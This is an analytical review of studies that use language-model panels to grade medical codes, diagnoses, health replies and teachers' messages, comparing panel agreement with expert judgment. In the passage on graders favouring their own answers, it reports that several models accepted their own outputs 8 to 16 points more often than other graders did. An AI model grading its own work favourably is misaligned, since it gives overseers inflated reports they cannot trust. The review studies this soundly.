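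The labels from the program in the challenge did not count toward the majority, but the program also scored higher against the majority (86) than against the individual annotators (76 on average). Its gain was about 9 points, compared with about 15 for the annotators, so roughly 5 or 6 of the annotators' points may come from their own votes counting toward the majority. This estimate is approximate and probably too low, because the researchers had derived a few of the program's rules from the majority labels, which probably increased its gain.

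Farkas and Szarvas take the program's higher score against the majority as a sign that voting brings the codes closer to the official guide. Voting does not remove habits that all the annotators share, though some are sensible. One report contained no clinical history, only the finding that the chest was normal. The annotators coded it as a routine chest X-ray because they knew it came from a radiology department. A grader with only the text and the guide might have rejected that code.

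In the study of outpatient letters, the two rheumatologists helped write the reference, and the panel could see their codes while writing it. Their codes matched the reference exactly on 78% of lines, compared with 62% for a commercial program. Some of their 16-point lead may come from helping to write the reference.

Farkas and Szarvas suggest measuring a fourth annotator whose codes do not affect the majority. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which examines model graders in software engineering, similarly compares a held-out human rater with the rest of the panel. An evaluator can do the same with models by comparing each grader with the majority of the others. With only three graders, the other two will sometimes disagree, leaving no majority, so this works better with a larger panel.

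### Model graders with a common coding policy

Coding policies can mislead an evaluator in two ways. Suppose three models judge whether the code for quadriplegia belongs on the constipation note. If all three tend to code only the reason for the visit, they will all reject the code, although the auditors found it defensible. If their policies differ, they may disagree, and the evaluator will suspect a mistake where there may be none.

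Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm, which infers errors from disagreement, is valid when the evaluator asks graders whether the note supports a particular code and the guidelines determine the answer. If the evaluator instead asks them to propose whole sets of codes, the alarm is not valid, because two different sets can both be right.

An evaluator can also give the graders a policy, such as "code every condition that the doctor treated today", and ask whether the codes follow it. The graders will probably agree more often because the question is more definite, but they will be agreeing on whether the codes follow that policy, and another hospital may have a different one.

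The scores in *Symphony for Medical Coding* suggest that models from different companies sometimes share a tendency to assign more codes than the reference contains. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of codes the model assigned for each code in the reference. On the notes coded by Yuan and colleagues' team, with access to coding tools, this ratio was about 2.0 for GPT-5.4 and 2.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 1.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. On outpatient notes from a large American provider, it was 1.4 for GPT-5.4 and 0.6 for Gemini. As graders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini might therefore accept many of the same extra codes on the first set and disagree on the second. However, these models were assigning codes rather than grading them, and some of the extra codes may have been defensible.

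Models can also learn the same coding policy from their training. Corti's *Introducing Symphony for Medical Coding* argues that models trained on human coders' work learn to leave out secondary diagnoses because the coders did. Corti has an interest in this argument because it sells a system that it says avoids the problem, but the mechanism is plausible. However, when Edin and colleagues, who also work for Corti, examined neurology notes from Britain's National Health Service, they often thought the note supported a more specific code than the human reference code. If every grader on a panel preferred specific codes, the panel would mark many of those human codes as wrong, and its agreement would not show whether the hospital's practice was acceptable.

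### What researchers have tested

Several studies use language models to check or compare codes, but none tests whether a panel's agreement is trustworthy. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a single grader to choose which of five models to train for coding. The models wrote definitions of the 50 most common codes in a Taiwanese hospital's records, and the grader compared the definitions in pairs. The top-ranked model, BioMistral, won 69% of its comparisons on average and, after training, coded the hospital's discharge summaries best, with an F1 of 0.78. The lowest-ranked model won 6% and reached an F1 of 0.66.

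This is encouraging evidence that a grader can help choose a model, but it comes from only five models, and the lowest-ranked one was far smaller than the others. The grader was also never given a patient's note. Codes have official definitions, so its task was much closer to having known answers than the task of deciding which codes a note supports. The best version of the trained model later scored 0.78 on new records from the same hospital and 0.64 at another hospital. Differences in coding habits, patients or documents may explain some of that drop.

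Yuan and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a verifier. It read a note and picked the right code from a list of near neighbours 77% to 90% of the time, depending on the list and the prompt. The right code was always on the list, which makes the test easier than real coding. When the verifier checked codes that models had proposed, F1 rose from 41.6 to 47.2 for a weak model but did not improve for a stronger one (55.6 before and 55.5 after).

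Some of the verifier's corrections fixed codes that were wrong under any coding policy, such as one for pain in the right knee when the note described the left. However, the scoring counted a code as right only if it matched the first team's. Shing and colleagues' auditors later rejected about a tenth of that team's codes on the notes they checked. Hnoohom, Termritthikun and colleagues (2026) likewise had language models accept or reject codes that an older program proposed for 19,801 discharge summaries.

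The closest thing to a test of agreement is a set of earlier results, listed by Edin and colleagues, in which a model reasoned through the same notes several times and combined its answers. Compared with a single attempt, this raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.44 on outpatient notes and from 0.30 to 0.41 on intensive-care records. On the outpatient notes, nearly all the gain came from finding more of the reference's codes. Precision barely changed (0.35 to 0.36), so combining the answers did little to remove codes absent from the reference.

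*Leveraging LLMs for Predicting Unknown Diagnoses from Clinical Notes* (2025) reports uneven results from voting on a related task. The best single run was right 59% of the time, while majority votes among five differently configured runs were right between 50% and 75% of the time, depending on the five runs chosen.

A model can also be highly consistent and still score very low. In *Large language models vs human for classifying clinical documents*, ChatGPT 4 gave the same code in two runs on 86% to 89% of discharge summaries but matched the answer key on only 22%. Five experienced human coders also had a median score of 22%. When the typical expert matches the key so rarely, the key or the scoring method is as suspect as the model.

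Having clinicians judge codes gives different results from comparing the codes with an answer key. *Large Language Models for Automated Icd-10 Coding of Obstetric Clinical Notes* tested six models on 1,117 discharge summaries in Brazilian Portuguese. The best, GPT-4o, had an F1 of only 0.15 against the human coders' full codes. When clinicians judged codes without knowing where they came from, they accepted 59% of the strongest model's codes and 77% of the human coders'. The acceptance rate ignores missing codes, so the 59% is not directly comparable with the F1. The clinicians preferred the human coders' codes to the model's, but they still rejected almost a quarter of the human codes, which had served as the answer key.

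A looser answer key also raises scores. Meijer (2026), in *How can a human-in-the-loop feedback mechanism improve the accuracy and reliability*, found that a model's diagnosis matched the main billed code for 67% of 100 hospital stays and at least one billed code for 85%. Some of that 18-point difference comes from valid secondary diagnoses that the strict rule counted as errors, but a looser rule will also accept more mistakes, so the higher figure is not necessarily fairer.

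None of these studies tested whether agreement among several language models grading the codes on patients' notes predicts which codes independent auditors would accept. Shing and colleagues audited only codes assigned by humans, so they did not test this either. We therefore don't know how often a unanimous panel of models would approve an indefensible code or reject a defensible one.

A direct test would need auditors to check the codes without telling them the panel's verdicts or who assigned each code, much as *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) did for codes attached to teachers' messages. The auditors would also have to look for missing codes, because a panel that only reviews proposed codes will miss any diagnosis that nobody coded. Comparing graders given the same written policy with graders given different ones would show how much of their agreement came from the shared policy.

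## Model panels compared with clinicians on medical answers

None of the coding studies compared a panel of models with independent auditors, but two 2026 studies made this kind of comparison for medical answers and found errors in opposite directions. In one, three models scored diagnoses about a point lower than specialists did on a five-point scale. In the other, four models accepted many answers that a clinician rejected.

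### Three models and two sets of specialists

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) uses cases from South African public hospitals. Pairs of specialists studied 300 cases and agreed on a diagnosis for each. They then scored an AI system's diagnosis of each case from 1 to 5 on four scales: the main diagnosis, the differential diagnosis (the conditions that could explain the patient's first symptoms), the reasoning, and how safe the patient would be if doctors acted on it. They also scored 30 diagnoses by the hospitals' own doctors. The panel of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored 3,334 diagnoses in all, so the comparison with specialists covers about a tenth of them.

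The models received the specialists' diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer, so they only had to compare an output with a reference, as in Cohere's first tests of model panels. To see how closely other experts would match the first specialists, Rouillard and colleagues gave a second set of expert panels the same information as the models and had them score 30 of the diagnoses.

| | Main diagnosis | Differential diagnosis | Reasoning | Safety |
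|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the first specialists: models' average | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Rank correlation with the first specialists: second specialists | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Points below the first specialists: models' average | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Points below the first specialists: second specialists | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The models ranked the diagnoses more like the first specialists than the second specialists did, but their scores were further from the first specialists' scores. With only 30 diagnoses, the second specialists' correlations are very uncertain (0.07 to 0.67 for the main diagnosis). The models' ranking was still closer when Rouillard and colleagues compared both groups on the same 30. Each model alone did almost as well as the average of all three, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.65 for the main diagnosis. The models agreed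 more closely with one another than with the specialists, although all three gave low scores.

A grader that is too strict on average can still miss a dangerous diagnosis. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error whenever the first specialists gave a diagnosis 1 or 2 for safety and another grader scored it at least three points higher. Among the dangerous diagnoses, the severe error rate was 4.2% for the models' average score (about 4 of 95) and 16.7% for the second specialists (probably 2 of 12). One error fewer would have halved the specialists' rate. Severe errors were also measured against the first specialists' scores, which were not always right. In one case the first specialists gave a diagnosis a low score for omitting tuberculosis, which it had included.

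On eight diagnoses, at least one model made a severe error, and on five of those, at least two did. If the models had erred independently at the same rates, the expected number of diagnoses with severe errors from two or more models would be less than one. Averaging therefore gave little protection, and o3 alone had a lower severe error rate (3.2%) than the panel.

### What calibration changed

The models' scores were too low but in roughly the right order, so Rouillard and colleagues corrected them with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an estimate of what the specialists would have given. Suppose the diagnoses that a model scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 received average scores of 2.0, 3.1, 2.9, 4.2 and 4.6 from specialists. The second and third averages are out of order, so the method merges them, giving 3.0 if the two groups are the same size. A model's 1 then becomes 2.0, a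 2 or 3 becomes 3.0, a 4 becomes 4.2 and a 5 becomes 4.6. The correction can create ties between a model's scores but never reverses their order.

Rouillard and colleagues fitted a curve for each model and each scale, and tested it on diagnoses they had left out of the fitting. The average shortfall disappeared on all four scales. This is almost automatic because the method matches the specialists' average on the data it learns from. The error on individual diagnoses is more informative. The average squared error equals the square of the average shortfall plus the variance of the differences, so one can also calculate the error that would have remained if the researchers had just added the average shortfall to every score.

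| Root mean squared error of the models' average | Main diagnosis | Differential diagnosis | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1.37 | 1.72 | 1.51 | 1.67 |
| Adding the average shortfall (calculated) | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.39 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.33 |

Most of the improvement came from raising the average. The fitted curves added little, and the calibrated safety scores were still typically off by 1.3 points on a five-point scale. An evaluator could use these scores to estimate how safe a system's diagnoses are on average, but a single score is a poor guide to whether a particular diagnosis would harm a patient.

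Calibration was hardly needed to rank systems. Rouillard and colleagues compared how the models and the specialists ranked eight sources of diagnoses. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was about 0.8 both before and after calibration, which means the two rankings disagreed on the order of about three of the 28 possible pairs.

A low score from the panel can also mean that the reference answer is wrong, and such scores helped to find doubtful hospital diagnoses. The models treated the ward doctors' diagnosis as correct and scored the AI systems against it. The lower the systems' safety scores, the more likely the specialists were to reject the ward diagnosis. They rejected 137 of 300, though the researchers had chosen 54% of the cases because every system had scored badly on them.

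### Replies to half a question

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested whether models notice that they lack information. Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with grading criteria, deleted the second half of the user's last message in each, and had four models reply. A reply was acceptable if it acknowledged the gap, expressed appropriate uncertainty or asked a question, and unacceptable if it answered confidently as if nothing were missing. The same four models then graded all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians labelled 50 of them without knowing which model had written each reply or how the models had graded it.

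| Grader | Replies accepted | Difference from the stricter clinician (52%) | Difference from the more lenient clinician (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 points | +14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 points | +10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 points | +2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 points | −4 points |

All four graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The two clinicians agreed on 74% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.47. Afrasyab suggests that they may have followed two defensible policies: one is to ask for the missing facts before advising, and the other is to give conditional safety advice while admitting uncertainty. If so, the share of acceptable replies depends partly on which policy the evaluator wants models to follow.

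These graders may have been lenient, and those of Rouillard and colleagues strict, because the tasks differed. A grader given a specialist's diagnosis can mark down every departure from it. Afrasyab's criterion could be met in three ways, so a grader might give credit for a brief caveat that a clinician would find inadequate. Neither study tested this explanation, but the contrast shows that no single correction for model strictness can work for all medical tasks.

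Requiring all four models to agree reduced the leniency but did not remove it. All four accepted 31 of the 50 replies, but the stricter clinician rejected eight of those and the more lenient clinician rejected five.

The deletions also caused problems. The 50 labelled replies came from 33 shortened conversations, and Afrasyab found that 14 of these could still be answered and seven were editing or administrative tasks in which a doctor's caution made little sense. Removing such cases made the graders look worse. Where necessary information was missing, their acceptance rate was 27 points above that of the human majority (the two clinicians and Afrasyab), compared with 14 points where the question was still answerable. Yet across all 200 replies, the graders were unanimous on 88% of those with information missing and on 65% of those to answerable questions. An evaluator who took agreement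 as a sign of reliability would therefore have trusted the graders most where they differed most from the human raters, though the groups are small and Afrasyab alone sorted the conversations.

### Ranking well and misstating a rate

An evaluator can combine the four verdicts in several ways, and the best way depends on the clinician. The table shows the number of mistakes on the 50 replies.

| Accept a reply if | Replies accepted | Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected, by the stricter clinician's labels | Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected, by the more lenient clinician's labels |
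|---|---|---|---|
| At least two graders accept it | 82% | 16 and 1 | 9 and 3 |
| At least three accept it | 70% | 12 and 3 | 7 and 7 |
| All four accept it | 62% | 8 and 3 | 5 and 9 |

By the stricter clinician's labels, requiring unanimity gives the fewest mistakes (11, compared with 17 under the loosest rule). By the other clinician's labels, the loosest rule does best, with 12 mistakes instead of 14. These differences are only a few replies and may not recur in a larger sample, but they show that an evaluator who consulted only one clinician could choose a different rule depending on which clinician it was.

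The middle rule accepts 70% of the 50 replies, the same rate as the more lenient clinician, but disagrees with that clinician on 14 of them. The rates match because the rule accepts seven replies the clinician rejected and rejects seven the clinician accepted. Mistakes cancelled out similarly under the minority veto on programming feedback.

Conversely, a panel can rank systems correctly but get their rates wrong. By the stricter clinician's labels, the middle rule accepts 88% of acceptable replies and 50% of unacceptable ones. Suppose it makes these errors equally often for every system. A system whose replies are acceptable 80% of the time would then score 81%, and one whose replies are acceptable 20% of the time would score 58%. The better system still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 60 points to 23, and the weaker system appears to succeed more often than it fails. These scores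 would lead to the right choice between the two systems, but could seriously mislead someone deciding whether the weaker one is safe enough to release.

An evaluator could use a clinician's labels to correct these rates, much as Rouillard and colleagues corrected their scores, but the corrected rates would reflect that clinician's grading policy. Using the stricter clinician's labels would lower the systems' rates considerably, while using the more lenient clinician's labels would leave the middle rule's overall rate unchanged.

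Leaving any one grader out of the panel did not change the order of Afrasyab's four systems. Opus gave the fewest overconfident replies and Gemini, the only smaller model of the four, gave the most. However, each clinician labelled only 12 or 13 replies per system, too few to confirm that order.

### One grader, 83% or 51%

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of model graders, 13 of which reported how often a grader agreed with medical experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. The lowest figure came from a task in which graders had to distinguish exact matches between medical terms from slightly broader or narrower ones, and the highest came from a check of multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. Panels tended to be near the top of the range, but they worked on different tasks from the single graders, so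 their higher agreement does not show that combining models helped.

A grader's measured agreement with experts can depend as much on how agreement is defined as on the task. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo and four medical experts each read 246 pairs of summaries and picked the better one or declared a tie. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same verdict as at least one expert on 83% of pairs and as the majority on 51%.

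The 83% is high partly because GPT-4 had to match only one of the four experts, who all agreed on just 19% of the pairs. On the other 81%, they gave at least two of the three possible verdicts. A grader choosing at random would have matched at least one expert on 60% of pairs or more (a third of the 19% plus two thirds of the 81%), and the majority about a third of the time. GPT-4 did better than chance by both definitions, but not by a wide margin.

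The 51% also doesn't prove that GPT-4 was a bad grader, because three or more experts agreed on only 54% of the pairs, leaving no clear majority to match on the rest. Average kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24, depending on the dataset. GPT-4 matched no expert on 42 pairs. Chen and colleagues found that it had declared a tie on 35 of these and, on the other seven, had chosen a summary that all four experts considered worse or no better.

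### When physicians disagree

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether a model's response met a particular criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they split on 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians accepting at random at that rate would have split on 35% of cases. Chance-corrected agreement was therefore only about 0.36.

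Differences in general strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance in labels, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the individual cases. This share includes disagreement between physicians, but also differences in quality that both physicians recognised and any inconsistency in a physician's own judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure that inconsistency because no physician judged the same case twice.

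The 2.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often physicians accept a response. The gap between two physicians chosen at random would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. Afrasyab's clinicians were 18 points apart, an unusually large gap, though chance may have widened it because there were only 50 replies. An evaluator who relies on one or two clinicians can therefore get a misleading acceptance rate even if most physicians are about equally strict.

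Missing information is another likely reason why Afrasyab's clinicians, who judged conversations with half a message deleted, disagreed on 26% of replies. Other physicians had sorted some of the HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or a question was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree on how a response should handle an open medical question, but they disagree more when they lack details about the patient.

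Filling in missing details should therefore make some medical references more reliable, but it will not remove most disagreement among physicians. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. No other feature that Borgohain and Mariathas tested explained much more, including the medical specialty, the wording of the criterion and the text of the response. When a test is meant to measure how a model handles missing information, the evaluator cannot supply that information, so the criterion has to specify what a good reply would do.

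### Agreement without a physician's caution

A German benchmark used more physicians per question and compared them with models on nearly equal terms. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), five models answered 3,800 questions from medical students' flashcards, and physicians and nine model graders marked the answers correct or incorrect. Ten physicians marked the answers to 200 core questions. Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, so that no physician's own vote inflated the result, and compared each model with the majority of all ten.

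Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the nine models, predicted the majority's verdict about as well as the average physician, with a kappa of 0.694 compared with 0.709. The other eight models did noticeably worse, with kappas between 0.327 and 0.616.

Combining models added almost nothing. Philipp and colleagues tried all 64 possible groups of one, three, five or seven models from the seven best graders. The best group, with five models, had a kappa of 0.6947, compared with 0.6936 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Even that gain may be luck, since they chose the group using the same 200 questions they measured it on.

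Philipp and colleagues calculated kappa only from answers on which both the physicians and the models gave a verdict, so it does not reflect how often either abstained. Physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and the median physician did so on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The two smallest models abstained on 4% to 6% of answers, but little more often on hard questions than on easy ones. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini gave a verdict on all 19,000 answers. A broadly trained model may have less reason to abstain than a specialist working outside their field, but both were still wrong on some answers, judged by the physicians' majority, and never referred any to a person.

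The studies disagree about whether graders favour their own answers. In the German study, four of five models accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than graders from other families did. Some of this difference may be general leniency, which the study did not adjust for. Afrasyab tried to adjust for it. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies overconfident, while the other graders judged 30% of them overconfident. Adjusting for GPT-5.5's leniency towards all systems reduced the gap from 16 points to 11, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Across all four models, though, the test gave the strongest evidence of favouritism it could, because none of the 23 other ways of pairing graders with systems produced a larger effect.

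Rouillard and colleagues found no such problem. Their graders scored diagnoses from their own company's models at most 0.04 points higher on the five-point scale. The graders could see the specialists' diagnosis, which should make them less likely to accept a mistake because they would have made the same one. If this is the reason, the result will not carry over to outputs that have no reference.

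### Clinicians checking labels written by models

A panel of models can also write the reference answers, with clinicians checking a sample. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing medical reasoning in patients' records, took its reference verdicts from a panel of three models and had clinicians review 75 cases, a tenth of the total. The clinicians chose among four verdicts and matched the reference on 64 of the 70 cases with a defined label, or 91% (with a 95% interval of about 83% to 96%).

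Two clinicians each reviewed 25 further checks. Kappa was 0.69 between the two clinicians, who gave the same verdict 80% of the time, and higher between each clinician and the reference (0.87 and 0.81). One would expect this if the reference were nearly always right and each clinician made occasional mistakes of their own.

However, the clinicians had read the three models' reports before they gave their verdicts. The reports were in random order without model names, so the clinicians could not favor a particular company, but the arguments could still influence them. If the reports persuaded each clinician to adopt the reference verdict about 90% of the time, whether or not it was right, two clinicians would agree on a little over 80% of cases. Influence could therefore produce nearly the same figures as accuracy. Asking some clinicians for a verdict before they see the reports would help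 to separate the two explanations.

In the check, clinicians who had seen the models' reasoning seldom objected to the result. This is useful evidence against gross errors, such as absurd verdicts from a misread scenario. It doesn't show how often clinicians working from the records alone would have reached the same verdict, or whether the clinicians in the check missed an error that all three reports contained.

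If the clinicians were right in every disagreement, 9% of the references would be wrong, and a system that always gave the right verdict would score 91%. These errors would matter when comparing strong systems, because a system that made the same mistakes as the three models could score higher than one that was always right. This would be especially likely if the tested system were one of those three. The size of that advantage can't be calculated from the 91%, which is an average over cases. Measuring it would require clinicians to judge both the cases where the tested system agrees with the reference and those where it differs.

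## Teachers' messages coded by people and models, then judged blind

People who review a model's answers tend to agree with them. In *Decoding Instructional Dialogue*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025) had two trained people code teachers' messages to an AI assistant by, for example, whether the teacher wanted a lesson plan or a test. When the two worked independently, their agreement with Claude 3.5 Haiku had a kappa of 0.38. When they reviewed Claude's codes instead, it rose to 0.83, and the kappa between the two people rose from 0.59 to 0.81. Claude's codes may have included some that they would have missed, but Liu and colleagues warn that people may also be too willing to accept a model's choices.

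*Agreement Is Not Quality* (July 2026) describes a study that removed this influence. Three trained people and five models independently coded 2,560 messages teachers had sent to an AI platform for schools, choosing from 72 codes. An education expert then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing who had produced them.

### What agreement suggested

The average Jaccard similarity between two people's codes was about 0.52 on the 284 messages that more than one person coded. The average between people's codes and models' codes was 0.30, on 2,210 messages. An evaluator following standard practice would conclude that the models were worse coders.

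The people had an advantage, though, because they had trained together while writing the definitions that the models later used. They may have shared habits that they never wrote down, and those habits may explain part of the gap between 0.52 and 0.30.

The more models chose a code, the more likely people were to have chosen it too. People chose 12% of the codes that only one of the five models chose, rising to 22% for two models, 31% for three, 49% for four and 63% for all five. For comparison, a similarity of 0.52 between two people implies that each chose very roughly 52% to 68% of the other's codes. Five models in agreement were therefore about as good a guide to a person's choice as one other person. The five models together missed 32% of the codes that people chose.

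One model's confidence could be a better guide than the whole panel's agreement. When Claude Opus gave a code a confidence of at least 0.9, people agreed 83% of the time, compared with 17% at its lowest confidence levels. But the same threshold would not work for every model. GPT-4o never reported a confidence above 0.9, and Gemini Flash's confidence barely predicted whether people would agree when it was between 0.5 and 0.9.

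All these percentages use the people's codes as the correct answers. If people left out a code that applied to a message, a unanimous panel that included it would count as wrong.

### What the expert preferred

Of the 855 pairs, 555 compared a person's codes with a model's. The expert had a clear preference in 515 of these, choosing the person's codes in 265 (51.5%) and the model's in 250 (48.5%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54), and the 95% interval for the people's share is 47% to 56%. So although the models had much lower agreement with people, the expert did not like their codes much less.

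The even split is an average over models of very different quality.

| | Similarity to people | Share of people's codes it found | Share of its codes people also chose | Expert preferred it to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.32 | 50% | 42% | 59% |
| Gemini Flash | 0.34 | 47% | 47% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 48% | 45% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 27% | 50% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.28 | 42% | 40% | 37% |

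Together, the top three models won 55% of their comparisons with people, and the bottom two won 39%. A study with only the top three might have found that the expert slightly preferred models, while one with only the bottom two would have found a clear preference for people.

Agreement with people was more useful for comparing the models with one another. The three models that coded most like people were also the three the expert liked best. They also agreed most with each other, although they come from three different companies. An evaluator who chose a model by either kind of agreement would have avoided the two weak ones. But the share of a model's codes that people also chose would have been misleading on its own, because GPT-4o scored highest on it. GPT-4o assigned few codes and left 41% of messages with none, compared with 2% for people.

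The researchers also ranked all eight coders with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each a score s such that the chance of the expert preferring coder i to coder j is

1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

Claude Opus came first with 0.351, followed by the best of the three people with 0.288. With scores that close, the expert would choose Opus over that person about 51.6% of the time, so the two are effectively tied. GPT-5.5 and Gemini Flash ranked above the other two people. GPT-4o came last with −0.524, and Opus would beat it in about 71% of comparisons.

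### A consensus that the expert rejected

For codes that appeared in only one of the two sets, the researchers also counted how often the expert preferred the set with the code.

| Code | Expert preferred the set with the code when a person had applied it | When a model had applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Special education | 64% | 64% |
| English language arts skills | 30% | 61% |
| Planning an entire lesson | 32% | 56% |
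| Inquiry and deep questions | 23% | 65% |
| Tiered scaffolding (help at several levels of difficulty) | 86% | 27% |
| Generating summative assessments (such as end-of-unit tests) | 75% | 21% |

The expert rejected the human consensus on the code for English language arts, which covers reading and writing skills. People used the code fairly consistently, with a similarity of 0.48. Yet the expert usually agreed with models that applied it and disagreed with people who did. The researchers attribute this to people sharing too narrow an interpretation of the code.

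Liu and colleagues had seen this difference in their earlier study, where people coded a teacher's most explicit aim and Claude added broader codes that the message implied. Suppose a teacher asks for discussion questions about a novel. A narrow coder records only the request for questions, while a broad coder adds that the task develops reading skills. If the human coders agreed during training to code narrowly, they will all leave out reading skills, and their agreement will look like evidence that this is correct. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. Observers who define engagement as raising a hand will agree almost perfectly about which students are engaged, but they will all miss engaged students who stay quiet.

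A narrow reading explains the 61% better than the 30%. If people had merely used the code too sparingly, they should have used it on the clearest cases, and the expert should have sided with them often on those messages. The 30% may be low because the expert chose between whole sets of codes. If a person chose only language arts and a model chose lesson planning and critical thinking, a preference for the model's set would count against the language arts code even if the expert thought that code was correct.

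The expert may also have preferred longer sets of codes. The top three models averaged between 1.64 and 2.10 codes per message, compared with 1.52 for people, and GPT-4o, which often assigned none, did badly. Length can't fully explain the expert's choices, because the expert usually rejected the models' extra codes for tiered scaffolding and summative assessments. Asking about each disputed code separately would have shown whether length influenced the expert.

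The figures for individual codes are also imprecise. Half the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases, and 11 preferences out of 18 (61%) would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 83%. The most extreme result, for unit planning, includes only three cases in which a person had applied the code, and the expert rejected all three.

As with clinical codes, whether the narrow reading is a mistake depends on what the codes are for. *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (Esbenshade, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used automatic topic labels to report on teachers in 12 school districts in Washington State. It reported that the AI's replies covered more teaching topics than the teachers' requests, and took this as a sign that the AI broadens the conversation. Someone counting what teachers explicitly ask for would want the requests coded narrowly. Broad coding could make the AI's contribution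 look larger or smaller, depending on whether it adds more topics to the replies or to the requests.

### Agreement without endorsement

The researchers considered only six codes suitable for automation, four of them without reservation. To qualify, a code needed high agreement between people and models, and the expert's rate of siding with models that applied the code had to be similar to or higher than the rate for people who applied it. The six include special education, on which people and models had a similarity of 0.53, but not generating feedback for students, where the similarity was higher, at 0.57.

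People and a model can agree closely on a code even when the expert rarely supports either's use of it, because the expert's preferences only bear on messages where the two disagree. Suppose both apply a code to 80 messages in which the teacher asks for exactly what the code describes, and each also applies it to 20 borderline messages where the other does not. Their similarity on this code is 80/120, or 0.67. The expert's preferences can bear only on the 40 borderline uses, and if nearly all of those are mistakes, the expert will endorse neither side. High agreement would then be a fair sign that the code works on obvious requests, but not that it works on borderline ones.

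The expert's choices cannot show whether the 80 shared uses were correct. A code that appears in both sets cannot make one better than the other, so the preferences do not reveal errors that people and models share. The expert could judge neither set adequate, and did so for 27 of the 855 pairs, but that judgment does not show which code was at fault.

Other checks on human labels can also miss errors that models share with people. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had models relabel 640 items from four datasets about whether texts were factually consistent. Two experts, who saw neither the original labels nor the models', then judged the items on which the two differed. They sided with the models on roughly 46% of these, with a range of 28% to 62% across datasets. Nahum and colleagues concluded that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong. But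 they assumed the original label was right whenever the models agreed with it, so the true error rates could be higher.

### What a second blind expert would add

Comparing two sets of codes is a sensible use of an expert's time. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes an experiment in which raters were more consistent when they picked the better of two short answers than when they graded each one separately (an alpha of 0.80 compared with 0.66). Blinding also works better with codes than with most kinds of output, because codes from a fixed list have no prose style. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI had professionals compare unlabelled work by people and models, acknowledges that habits such as frequent dashes could reveal which work came from a model. With codes, an unusually short or long set might still offer a clue.

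The education expert's preference for one set doesn't show that the other was wrong. The expert called both sets adequate in only 3% of pairs. By contrast, the auditors of clinical codes judged each code separately and accepted most of both teams' codes. The education expert may have rejected many sets that were defensible but slightly worse.

With only one expert, we also can't tell a considered judgment from a personal habit or a near coin toss. The professionals in Patwardhan and colleagues' study agreed with one another 71% of the time. If experts on teaching are similar, and their errors are independent, each would pick the better set about 82% of the time. Such errors pull every result towards an even split, so a coder that was really better in 60% of pairs would win only about 56.5% of them. Allowing for this would widen the interval for the people's share from 47–56% to about 45–59%.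 Agreement could well be lower than 71% here, because the pairs consist of messages that the coders had disagreed about. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed on only 60% of the texts that models disagreed on.

A second expert judging the same pairs blind would replace this borrowed figure with a measured one. The results for individual codes would benefit most. If both experts preferred the models' use of the language arts code, the three people probably did read it too narrowly. If the second expert sided with the people, the code would have two defensible readings, and its definition would need to specify which one applies. The researchers accept that another expert might have endorsed the people's interpretation.

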